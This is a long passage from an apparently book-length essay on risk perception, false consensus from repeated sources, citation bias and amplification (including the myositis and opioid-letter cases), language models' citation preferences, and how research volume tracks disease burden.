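Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, added dread to the comparison. In their first study, 33 Swiss students judged which of two cancers killed more people. Where both measures made a prediction, deaths among the students' acquaintances predicted 74% of the choices and dread predicted 54%, hardly better than chance. When the students said how much the government should spend to prevent a single death from each cancer, the figures were 60% and 62%. So feelings seem to affect how much people want spent on a risk more than they affect how common people think it is.

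In the second study, 85 students estimated deaths from the 41 causes on Lichtenstein's list. Their estimates correlated with Swiss death statistics at 0.92, compared with 0.46 for the cancers in the first study. The estimates also correlated strongly with the number of deaths the students could recall among acquaintances (0.87), but only weakly with the number they could recall from news, films and novels (0.38). Once the researchers took acquaintances and dread into account, they found no sign of further influence from the media.

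Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, then reanalysed the original American data together with the German and Swiss data. The media over-represented dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but only the Americans of the 1970s overestimated those causes, and the statistical evidence for this was only moderate. The combined data favoured, by odds of between 5 to 1 and 7 to 1, the conclusion that people do not exaggerate dramatic causes. Pachur also found other data sets that had judgments but no measure of media coverage, and most of them supported the same conclusion.

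This evidence seriously weakens one of the most repeated findings in the study of risk. It doesn't refute the finding, because the three samples were small groups of mostly students, and Pachur compared rankings, which can miss errors in the size of estimates. He also notes that the media could still affect how worried people are or what they want politicians to discuss. So the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein described, in which public talk makes a danger seem more likely, could still work through fear and demands for action, even if readers don't believe that a much-reported cause kills more people.

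We also don't know how far these results carry over to catastrophes that have never happened, such as nuclear winter, because nobody knows a victim of one. Even for cancer, the students in the Swiss study knew so few victims that their acquaintances could separate only a quarter of the pairs. In the second Swiss study, the choices of about a third of the students best fitted a rule of considering acquaintances first and then, if that gave no answer, dread. Another third seemed to combine the two. I suspect people rely more on dread, and perhaps on the media, when they know of no cases themselves, but experiments with familiar causes of death can't establish this.

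### Repetition taken for agreement

Repetition can also mislead people about how many others hold an opinion. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) tested this in six experiments, reported in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*. According to Scientific American's *Everyone Agrees*, volunteers read opinions from a fictional focus group on preserving open space. Some saw the same opinion from several members, while others saw one member express it several times.

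When one person repeated an opinion three times, the volunteers took it to be widespread in the group, even when they were fully aware that it all came from one speaker and so should have counted once. *Loudest Voice = Majority Opinion*, a summary of the research for general readers, reports that the single speaker had 90% of the effect of three people expressing the opinion. Weaver and colleagues attribute this to familiarity: the opinion comes to mind easily, and people remember hearing it better than they remember who said it.

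Foster and colleagues found something similar in 2012 with eyewitness reports. People were more confident in a claim when they read it three times, and it made no difference whether one witness or three had made it. The study measured belief in the claim rather than its popularity, so it isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that the effect goes beyond focus groups.

Documents about risks more often make the same claim and cite the same study than repeat one another word for word. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested this case in four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*. Some participants read agreeing reports that drew on separate primary sources, while others read agreeing reports that all drew on one primary source. Both groups were equally confident in the conclusion, even when participants had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

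Reports that only repeat the same source together count as one independent report, but the participants treated them as fully independent.

The participants' judgments are partly defensible. A reporter who relies on a source may have checked it first, so five reporters who chose the same source tell us a little more than one. The participants may also have doubted that the separate sources were independent, since economists or doctors often use the same data. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes tested this second explanation in 2022. They found the same illusion when it was unclear whether the sources had worked independently. But people gave more weight to the separate sources when the researchers made the independence obvious and compared both kinds of consensus with a case of no consensus.

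People can tell true consensus from false if someone makes the difference clear. A mention count hides the difference because it removes the citations that would let a reader trace several claims to one source.

### Cascades in the laboratory and in a music market

In these experiments, participants had only other people's reports. In an information cascade, people also have their own evidence but disregard it to follow others. The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt turned this model into a game in 1997. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark balls and one light. A die roll decided which urn was used. Each player in turn drew a ball, looked at it in private, put it back and announced a guess about which urn was in use. Players earned money for correct guesses.

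As in the model, a third player who sees two matching guesses should follow them even if her own ball disagrees. Players did this often enough that cascades formed in a little over 70% of the rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. In some of these cascades, players settled on the wrong urn, as the theory predicts.

Later experiments suggest that people resist the crowd more than the theory predicts. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 of them in 2010. Going against one's own evidence pays off whenever that evidence is more likely than not to be misleading, but on average players did so only when the odds that it was misleading were above 2 to 1. This stubbornness costs the player money but helps everyone who chooses later, because a choice that reflects the player's own draw adds information.

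That may seem to contradict the finding that people trust repeated reports too much. The difference could be that the players had a ball of their own to compare with the crowd's choices, while the readers in the consensus experiments had no evidence of their own. If so, a long list of mentions should mislead specialists with their own data less than officials or funders who only read what others have written. These experiments did not test that comparison.

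The urn experiments had only a handful of players, and their question had a right answer. Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied a much larger group in 2006. On their website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were placed, without knowing it, in one of eight separate "worlds", and also saw how often earlier visitors in their world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

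Visible counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. They also made it harder to predict which songs would succeed, because different songs became popular in different worlds. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. The gap in popularity and the unpredictability both increased when the site listed songs in order of downloads.

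Salganik and Watts later showed 12,207 people false download counts, with the counts for popular and unpopular songs swapped. Most songs then kept the popularity that the false counts gave them, although the very best eventually recovered. The false counts also reduced total downloads.

Researchers who see that a risk already has many papers may be in a similar position to these listeners. If so, a very high or very low count would still be some evidence of how important the risk is, but much of the order in the middle would be luck. The effect may be weaker in research, because a paper takes far more effort than a download and its author has usually looked at some evidence. The larger difficulty is that Salganik and his colleagues could see the role of luck only by comparing eight worlds. Research on risks has happened once, so there is no other world to compare a count from the literature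 with.

### Whether concern about one AI risk displaces another

People sometimes assume that the total amount of attention is fixed, so that every mention of one risk takes attention away from others. For example, critics of the debate about AI often say that warnings about human extinction distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks.

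The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout. The University of Zurich, where the study was done, calls it the first to provide systematic data on the question. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, takes the result as an example of a general rule that concern about one problem seldom displaces concern about another, though it accepts that there are exceptions.

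Campaigners' own research also suggests that messages about immediate harms are more effective. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for advocacy and policy groups, tested messages about AI and report that public concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, while campaigns centred on extinction haven't produced lasting mobilisation. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding about what people worry about most. But it concerns which message works best, and a message about extinction could work poorly without reducing anyone's concern about jobs.

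The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi are large, and random assignment means that the headlines caused the changes in concern. But the experiments tested a narrow version of the distraction argument. Reading a few headlines is very different from following the news for years. Participants could also say they were very worried about every risk on the list, without having to choose which one to campaign on or fund.

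The results are therefore evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of *concern*, but other kinds of attention are limited. A newspaper has limited pages, a parliament has limited sitting days and a researcher has perhaps forty years of work. Mention counts measure these limited kinds of attention, so a risk can lose mentions to another risk while just as many people worry about it as before. For example, researchers who switched to COVID-19 in 2020 did not necessarily become less worried about AI.

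## How citations pile up on a claim

In experiments by Yousif and colleagues, readers trusted several reports that shared one source as much as reports with separate sources. Scientific papers name the works they rely on, so a patient reader can avoid this mistake by following the references back to see how much data a popular claim rests on.

### A claim about a muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced citations for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had stated this, and it was guiding research and treatment trials.

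Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, searched PubMed, an index of medical literature, and found 766 papers that might discuss beta amyloid or two related molecules in muscle disease. Of these, 242 addressed the claim. He recorded what each one said about it and which papers it cited in support. He also noted whether each paper contained its own data on the claim, reviewed the disease, or described experiments on animals or cell cultures. A colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with data. The resulting network had 675 citations, of which 636 supported the claim, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical.

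He then counted citation paths, chains in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. Paths multiply quickly. If a paper cites three reviews and each review cites the same three experiments, nine paths lead from that paper to the three experiments. In the whole network, 220,553 paths supported the claim and 28 were critical of it.

Very little data supported the claim. Four papers, all from one laboratory, reported finding the molecules in patients' muscle fibres, and two of them probably described mostly the same data. Another six papers had data that weakened or refuted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, found no affected fibres in 28 of 35 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more, from the same laboratory as the four supportive papers, found that two of the molecules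 also appear in regenerating muscle in other diseases, so their presence may not be specific to this one.

Later authors mostly ignored the six critical papers. Of 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones (about 50 each) and 6% to the six critical ones (about two each). Greenberg calls this citation bias. It depended on the result, not on who obtained it, since the critical papers from the favoured laboratory were also rarely cited. One group that had published a critical paper later made 104 citations to other data papers about beta amyloid without ever citing its own critical results.

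His second term, amplification, means that support for a claim grows through papers that have no data on it. All ten data papers had been published by about 1995. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold and the number of supportive paths rose 777-fold. Of all the paths, 95% ran through four review articles by one research group.

The third distortion is invention, which creates facts through citation. For example, one paper suggested that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating outright that the deposits come first. In another case, researchers found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited this as confirmation of the claim, and over ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths.

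Greenberg also requested 27 funded research proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, of which eight contained citation bias or invention. The proposals made 23 citations to the data papers. Twenty went to supportive papers, two misreported a critical paper as supportive, and one acknowledged critical evidence. Some applicants used the distorted claims to justify their proposed work. A funder who judged the topic's importance by how often applicants and reviewers mentioned it would have been counting the same four papers repeatedly.

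Greenberg studied only one claim, which he chose for its importance to patients, and he ran no experiments to test whether it was true. He also offers fairly innocent explanations for the pattern. Authors who fail to find something have little more to write about it, and many authors may never have heard of the critical papers because no review mentioned them. He suggests that the literature may be an information cascade. The network is consistent with that, but we can't tell from it whether authors ignored their doubts or had no evidence of their own.

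People can also be biased without noticing. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecture on cognitive biases in research, Dorothy Bishop says she used to cite three twin studies showing that genes strongly affect children's language problems. When a fourth study found something very different, she left it out of her talks for a year or two, although she knew the results well and had worked with its authors.

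Peter Gøtzsche had already found citation bias in 1987 in reports of trials of anti-inflammatory drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. He compared the earlier trials each report cited with those it could have cited. Of the 111 reports, 44 cited too many trials that favoured the new drug, 22 cited too few, and ten had a balanced selection. In the other 35, no bias was possible because all the references had the same outcome. The favourable trials weren't of better quality. The bias was much milder than in Greenberg's network.

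### Five sentences about addiction

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received opioids, and found four cases of addiction among those with no history of it. They concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. The letter gave no information about people who take opioids at home for months to treat back pain.

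Leung and colleagues found 608 works that had cited this letter up to March 2017 (*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, 2017). Other letters the journal published around the same time had a median of 11 citations. In 439 of the citing works (72%), the authors used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. The Washington Times (2017) reported that 491 didn't mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. One author, quoted by CBS News, wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

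Citations of the letter increased considerably after 1995, when the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market. The letter's evidence hadn't changed since 1980, so presumably more people wanted a reference for the safety of opioids. Prescriptions of strong opioids also rose sharply, and between 1999 and 2015 prescription opioids killed more than 183,000 people in the United States.

David Juurlink, who led the analysis, told CBS News that the letter was the key piece of literature that helped manufacturers convince front-line doctors. He may be right, but a count of citations can't separate the letter's influence from that of the sales campaigns. The count shows that hundreds of authors used a few sentences about one group of patients to support a claim about another.

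Large samples of citations give a better idea of how common such errors are than famous disasters do. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) mentions an earlier check of 3,347 citing claims in top psychology journals, which found that about 19% left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the cited work. Chen and colleagues used a language model to compare 13 million pairs of sentences, each a citing sentence and the closest matching claim in the cited paper. They found a "telephone effect": when a paper reports an original finding inaccurately, later authors who cite both that paper and the original also stray further from the original.

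### What a citation count measures

Most citations are probably accurate enough, and citation counts contain information about quality. The best evidence comes from the British government's assessment of university research, in which panels of experts grade publications. In 2019, Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman compared the 2014 grades with citation data. For whole institutions, citations matched the panels' grades relatively well in physics, clinical medicine and public health, and the two concluded that citations might replace peer review in those fields.

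This is better evidence for using citations to judge institutions than to judge single papers, because an institution submits many publications and much of the luck in their individual counts averages out. Some panels also had citation data when they graded, so their grades weren't fully independent of the citation counts.

Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) compared citations to papers whose experiments had been repeated by three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had received about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is interesting.

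The size of this gap is uncertain. It was widest for *Nature* and *Science*, where the project covered 21 experiments and only eight failed, so a few famous papers could account for much of it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also found that failed replications made no difference to later citations, but Cory Clark and colleagues disputed this in 2023. They followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that the failures reduced citations by an average of 14%. Even if that is right, most of the citations continued, so a high count is weak evidence that a particular finding is true.

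Luck has a lasting effect on citations because papers that people have already noticed are easier to find and cite, an effect called cumulative advantage. In 2009, Asif-ul Haque and Paul Ginsparg studied the daily announcements of new physics preprints. Astrophysics papers that landed at the top of the list by chance, rather than because their authors had timed the submission, later had a median citation count 44% higher than papers further down.

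Authors also copy references from each other. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury noticed that the same misprints recur in physics bibliographies. From the way these spread, they estimated that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists. This means that many citations aren't the result of separate searches, although someone who copies a reference may still have read the cited paper.

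Low counts can mislead too. In 1958 William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a way to make graphite oxide, and their paper received little attention for decades. Qing Ke and colleagues, who searched in 2015 for papers that became widely cited long after publication, date the sudden rise in its citations to 2007. By then physicists had isolated graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, and graphite oxide was a convenient starting material for making it. The early count probably reflected how useful the method was at the time, but it was a very poor predictor of how useful it would become.

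### References suggested by language models

Researchers now use language models to find literature and draft reference lists, which could lead to more copying of citations. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the titles, abstracts and publication details of 10,000 papers and had it suggest references without searching the literature. About 43% of its suggestions matched real publications. Of those, around 90% were among the 10% most cited works in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' actual references.

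A model working from memory will mostly remember works that appear often in its training data, so it is not very surprising that models favor highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models, found that the median citation count of their genuine references ranged from 359 to 1,132, compared with medians of 50 to 100 in the fields concerned. But that comparison exaggerates the difference between models and human authors, who also prefer papers with more citations than the median.

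Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison between models and people in *Citing Less Critically*. They took 1,746 papers on language processing, hid one citing sentence at a time, and asked six models to write a replacement with the same number of references. When the citation supported a claim, the papers the models chose were cited up to 4.5 times as often as those the human authors chose. When the citation criticised earlier work or contrasted with it, the gap was much smaller, and two models chose less cited papers than people did.

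The models were also less critical, contrasting the citing work with the cited work or disagreeing with it in 11–17% of cases, compared with 19% for human authors. When the human sentence was contrasting, 12.5–31% of the replacements supported the cited work instead, while the reverse change happened in less than 8% of cases. Giving one model live web search made almost no difference to the tone. If authors accept such drafts, the models will add to the kind of citation bias that Greenberg found, even when every reference is real.

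It is less clear why models pick particular papers, but prestige may be one reason. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, showed eight models sets of ten computer science papers and asked for the best one on a given question. They then swapped the authors' details, journals or conferences, and citation counts between prestigious and obscure papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. This changed 39% of the recommendations, ranging from 22% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 63% for a small open model.

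Some of those changes may be noise, since models at their default settings can answer the same question differently. A second test shows the direction of the changes more clearly. When Jinadu and colleagues gave a middling paper an inflated record, 22% of recommendations changed, and 68% of those changes favoured a paper with more prestige. Yet the models chose the inflated papers only about 6% more often than chance, and GPT-5.4 chose them slightly less often than chance. So prestige affects the models' choices, but the newer models don't always pick the paper that looks most prestigious.

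Models also favour the same papers when signs of status are hidden. For *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 120 real papers on one machine learning technique, invented new author names, reassigned the years, and hid the citation counts and journals. Eleven models then wrote short reviews and position pieces. Each piece could cite at most ten papers from a random set of thirty. The tenth of the papers cited most often in these pieces received 23–30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice.

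Eight human experts did the same task on 53 of the sets, and their combined choices looked random. One person completed 41 of those sets, so this is weak evidence about experts in general. The evidence that models agree with each other is stronger. A single shared pattern explained 68–73% of the variation in their preferences, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. Even the best mixture of models still had 55% of the excess concentration. Recommendations of the same paper from eleven models are therefore equivalent to far fewer than eleven independent recommendations.

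So far, though, published papers don't show the narrowing you would expect from these experiments. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints and used the style of the abstracts to identify authors who had started using language models. Compared with similar authors who hadn't, they began to cite works that were about four months newer and had 2% fewer citations. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) likewise finds that papers written with a model's help cite more references on a wider range of topics, though it warns that some may be only loosely relevant.

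Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, when many authors may have been using models to polish their English rather than to choose references. Authors can also reject a model's suggestions, which the experiments didn't allow. The experiments show fairly clearly that models tend to suggest well-known work, but it's still unclear whether this has made citation counts more concentrated.

### Tracing a claim to its primary sources

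A reader who wants to know how much evidence supports a claim can do a small version of Greenberg's analysis. She first writes down the exact claim, including whom or what it covers, because "addiction is rare" and "addiction is rare in hospital patients" need different evidence. She then takes several documents that make the claim and looks up the works they cite for it. If a cited work has no data of its own, she follows its references until she reaches a measurement or an experiment, or can trace the claim no further. For a forecast, the primary source is the survey, model or argument that first produced the number, so ten reports that take a probability from the same survey have one primary source for it.

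At each step she needs to read the passage, not just the title. Of the 37 citations Greenberg found for the idea that beta amyloid comes first, nine led to papers that didn't discuss the timing. She should also note who collected the data and whether two papers describe the same patients. Four papers from one laboratory share methods and perhaps samples. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the four would count as 1.6 independent sources.

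Following references backwards finds only papers that somebody has cited, which is a serious weakness. In the myositis literature, it would have led almost always to the four supportive papers and hardly ever to the six critical ones. Gøtzsche warned of the same problem in searching for drug trials through reference lists. Greenberg found the neglected papers because he searched the whole index for the molecules and the disease. The reader therefore also needs to search by subject, preferably including words for a negative result.

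This takes time, which is one reason few people do it. *Micropublications* proposes publishing scientific claims in a form that computers can process. Authors could then cite individual claims instead of whole papers, and software could trace a claim to its data and methods. AI tools can already do part of the search, but they need access to the literature. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested whether five tools could find the 102 articles covered by an existing review. None found more than half of them without a university's journal subscriptions, but two coding agents found far more once they had access. A tool that can't open the critical papers will make the literature look more one-sided than it is, so readers should check which papers it failed to open before counting the sources on each side.

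## Research papers compared with the burden of disease

Tracing citations shows how much evidence supports a claim, but checking whether more harmful risks get more attention requires a separate measure of harm. The best one comes from health research, where epidemiologists estimate how much illness and early death each disease causes in almost every country. An analyst can compare these estimates with the number of papers on each disease.

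### How researchers measure burden and count papers

The usual unit of disease burden is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. For each death, the analyst counts the years the person could still have expected to live, and for each case of illness, multiplies its length in years by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). Suppose a disease kills one person who could have expected 35 more years, and leaves ten others ill for two years each with a weight of 0.3. The death adds 35 DALYs and the illnesses add 10 × 2 × 0.3 = 6, for a total of 41.

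Some of the inputs to disease burden estimates are conventions. *The H-Index as a Quantitative Indicator of the Relative Impact*, a study of human diseases, explains that the World Health Organization used Japanese life expectancy as the standard for everyone, so a death at 50 counts the same in Malawi as in Japan. *Burden of infectious disease studies in Europe and the United Kingdom*, a review of 105 studies, found less agreement on disability weights and life tables than on the rest of the method.

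Counting the papers on each disease is also difficult, because the standard subject headings that librarians assign to PubMed articles don't match the disease categories in the burden data. Researchers used to link the two through the codes that hospitals use for diagnoses and billing. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, instead asked the language model GPT-4o about roughly a million pairings of a heading with a disease. They checked the results against matches made by two heart specialists. The model classified 94.9% of articles correctly, compared with 67.0% for the older method, which mostly erred by missing relevant papers. The specialists covered only heart and circulatory diseases, but a rougher check on other diseases gave similar results.

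A disease can look neglected because its headings match badly. Papers on basic biology that name no disease are not counted, and a paper on two diseases is counted twice. Schmallenbach and colleagues analysed 8.6 million links between papers and diseases, which came from 6.7 million different papers.

### Research money in the United States

In an influential early study from 1999, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, spent on each of 29 conditions in 1996 with several measures of the condition's burden. The numbers of new and existing cases were unrelated to funding, and deaths predicted it only weakly. DALYs predicted funding best but explained just 39% of the variation.

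In 1998, two years after the spending in that comparison, an expert committee advised the NIH to pay more attention to burden. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the comparison for 2006 and found that DALYs now explained 33%. A condition with twice the DALYs received on average only 37% more money. These are some of their figures, with the cost per DALY worked out from them:

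| Condition | DALYs in North America, 2004 | NIH funding, 2006 | Funding per DALY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuberculosis | 10,000 | $150 million | $15,000 |
| AIDS | 583,000 | $2,902 million | $4,980 |
| Breast cancer | 684,000 | $718 million | $1,050 |
| Diabetes | 1,473,000 | $1,038 million | $705 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 3,048,000 | $398 million | $131 |
| Depression | 4,564,000 | $335 million | $73 |
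| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 1,647,000 | $67 million | $41 |

Gillum and colleagues calculate that depression received $719 million less than the NIH typically spends on a condition with that many DALYs. The typical amount isn't necessarily the right one. If the NIH had divided the money for the 29 conditions in proportion to DALYs, depression would have received almost $2 billion.

Carter and Gevorkian (2024) later found a much weaker relationship between NIH funding and disease burden. Across 27 diseases, none of their five measures of burden explained as much as 3% of the variation in funding. Without HIV/AIDS, the figure was still under 10%. They attribute a recent decline to new spending on Alzheimer's disease.

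The difference from 33% may be mostly due to scale. Gillum and colleagues took logarithms of both funding and burden, which reduces the influence of extreme cases such as AIDS. In plain dollars and DALYs, the figure in their table is less than 1%, or about 8% without AIDS, which is close to what Carter and Gevorkian found. Diseases with a very large burden tend to get more funding than those with a very small one, but a disease's burden is of little help in predicting how many dollars it gets.

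### Infectious diseases

*Analysis of research intensity on infectious disease by disease burden* (Furuse, 2019) compared the number of papers with DALYs for 52 infectious diseases. *Research intensity for neglected tropical diseases and other infectious diseases* (Komorizono, Tamaki and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Furuse, extended the work to 67 diseases and to the years of the pandemic. It found a correlation of 0.41 between the logarithms of papers and DALYs for 2020–2023. This is clearly better than chance, but burden explains only about 17% of the variation.

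Both studies draw the line that best fits the relationship between papers and burden for most diseases, leaving out extreme cases, and score each disease by how far above or below the line it lies. In both, HIV and influenza had far more papers than other infections with a similar burden, while paratyphoid fever had far fewer.

Paratyphoid fever isn't on the official list of neglected tropical diseases. Chagas disease, leishmaniasis and leprosy are, yet Medical Xpress' *Is that really a neglected disease?* (2019) reports that Furuse found a lot of research on all three relative to their burden. Komorizono and colleagues found no significant difference between the typical scores of listed and unlisted diseases. The list is therefore a poor guide to which infections researchers overlook.

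Komorizono and colleagues also asked whether COVID-19 had drawn research further away from these diseases. Scores fell significantly for three of the 18 listed diseases and 12 of the 48 others, so the listed diseases did no worse as a group. However, the scores are relative. If COVID-19 had halved the number of papers on every other infection, the points and the line on the graph would have dropped together, and no score would have changed.

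### Diseases of rich and poor countries

Comparing infections only with one another hides a bigger imbalance. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues, 2020) compared the worldwide burden of 134 diseases of all kinds in 2010 with the papers published on them from 2010 to 2014. It grouped the diseases by how much more burden each causes per person in poor and middle-income countries than in rich ones.

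Diseases with a greater burden in rich countries, such as breast cancer and Alzheimer's disease, caused 13% of the world's DALYs and were the subject of 34% of the papers. Diseases found almost only in poorer countries, such as malaria and diarrhoeal diseases, caused 14% of the DALYs and were the subject of 4% of the papers. The first group had about ten times as many papers per DALY.

The main reason is where researchers work. Rich countries have 10% of the world's disease burden but produce close to 80% of the papers, while the poorest countries produce 0.6%. In the poorest countries, 36% of papers deal with diseases found almost only in poorer countries, but those papers make up just 6% of the world's research on these diseases. Rich countries produce 58% of that research, though it accounts for only 3% of their papers.

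So even if researchers in Boston and Malawi each study what matters at home, the combined count will still follow Boston's health problems. This explanation fits middle-income countries less well. In the lower-middle-income group, where India produces most of the papers, diseases of rich countries get about three times the share of research that their local burden would suggest.

### A gap that narrowed without a change in research

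These comparisons each cover a few years, but Schmallenbach and colleagues followed 16 broad groups of disease from 1999 to 2021. For each year they compared each group's share of papers with its share of DALYs, and summarised the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum of *p* · ln(*p*/*q*) over all groups, where *p* is a group's share of DALYs and *q* is its share of papers. It is zero when the shares match exactly.

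The gap between research and the burden of disease halved between 1999 and 2019, almost entirely because the burden changed. Recalculating the gap with each disease's share of research held at its 1999 value gave almost exactly the same decline. When the burden was held constant and only the research changed, the gap didn't shrink at all. The world's papers were divided among diseases in virtually the same way in 2019 as in 1999.

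A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose two diseases each cause half of all DALYs, but one gets 80% of the papers and the other 20%, giving a divergence of 0.22. If better sanitation then cuts the second disease's share of the burden to 40%, the divergence falls to 0.10, though no researcher has changed topic. In the real data, infections, maternal and newborn conditions and malnutrition had large burdens and few papers, and their share of the burden fell.

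A Georgia Tech summary, *Study Reveals Risk of Widening Divide in Global Health Research*, calls the improvement "mostly accidental". That fairly describes how researchers chose their topics, but it may understate the effect of the research. Earlier work on vaccines and treatments probably helped to reduce some of these burdens, and holding the shares of papers constant doesn't measure that contribution. A successful field can even look over-researched, because its papers remain in the count after the deaths have stopped.

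The gap between research and disease burden has narrowed, but it may well start to widen. The share of burden from heart and circulatory diseases has risen by about four percentage points, while research on them has hardly responded. Schmallenbach and colleagues project that the gap will grow from 0.18 in 2021 to 0.27 in 2050. They estimate that if the US government also stopped funding research led from other countries, the gap would be 25% wider within five years than otherwise, partly because American money supports 41% of the papers on HIV/AIDS and other sexually transmitted infections led from sub-Saharan Africa. The projections extend recent trends in a straight line for decades, so the direction is more believable than the exact numbers.

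Research did respond quickly to one large change in disease burden. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis, the group that includes COVID-19, rose from about 8% of the world's DALYs in 2019 to 16% in 2021. Their share of papers rose from 3% to between 12% and 14%. *On the unfairness of the fair share principle for health research* (2025) notes that some critics called this shift in research "covidization" and feared a loss of expertise on other infections.

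### Research within countries

Work on 204 countries and territories gives a more favourable picture. Garg and Fetzer (2025) used language models to identify the diseases studied, the countries the data came from, and the funders in articles from 524 leading medical journals. They found that research had become twice as responsive to a country's own disease burden since 1990. A later version, *Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks*, by Zhou, Garg and Fetzer, reports that responsiveness had more than doubled. Maternal and newborn conditions, malnutrition and many infections were still under-studied.

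Garg and Fetzer also found that research on a disease rose quickly and stayed higher after the World Health Organization issued an outbreak alert. The response was much stronger in the 2010s than in the 1990s, and it was strongest for the most lethal threats.

This and the finding that research has barely moved can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. *(How) Do Health Shocks Reallocate Research Direction?*, by Zhou, Garg and Fetzer, describes its method as following each disease within each country over time. Suppose strokes become more common in one country and malaria in another. Researchers in the first country switch ten papers from malaria to stroke, and those in the second switch ten from stroke to malaria. Both countries have responded to their own needs, but the world totals haven't changed.

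Paper counts track changes in the harm a disease does fairly well during outbreaks, but poorly when the world's burden of disease changes gradually over decades. A sudden rise in papers on a disease is therefore better evidence that something has happened than a large total is evidence that the disease does a lot of harm.

### Why the studies disagree

Whether tuberculosis looks neglected depends on the comparison. Among the 29 American conditions, it received over 1% of the money for about 0.04% of the DALYs, so it looks generously funded. Globally, it looks under-researched. In *The relationship between publication volume of biomedical research and burden of disease*, Hagenaars, de Kruif and colleagues matched papers to 77 diseases and groups of diseases, and found that tuberculosis caused 1.60% of the global burden in 2012 but received 0.74% of the papers. Yet Furuse lists it among the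 most heavily researched infections relative to their burden. Tuberculosis gets more papers per DALY than most other infections, which get few, but it gets far fewer than breast cancer.

None of these answers is wrong. An American agency that serves American patients might use the first, and a foundation choosing among all the world's health problems needs the second. A funder that can pay only for work on infections would use Furuse's.

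The most pessimistic result comes from a worldwide comparison across all diseases, *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans, Shim and Ioannidis, 2014). It found that global burden explained none of the distribution of health research published the following year. Diseases with more burden had fewer randomised trials and animal studies. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues point out that the same study found a closer match within countries.

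The comparison also depends on how finely the analyst divides diseases. Hagenaars and colleagues found that breast, lymphoid, colorectal, liver and stomach cancers had similar burdens after accounting for what existing treatments can relieve, but the number of papers differed sevenfold. A chart with a single bar for "cancer" would hide this difference. Broad categories can also make research and burden look more closely matched, because a category such as "injuries" combines many problems and so has more papers and DALYs.

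### What else attracts research

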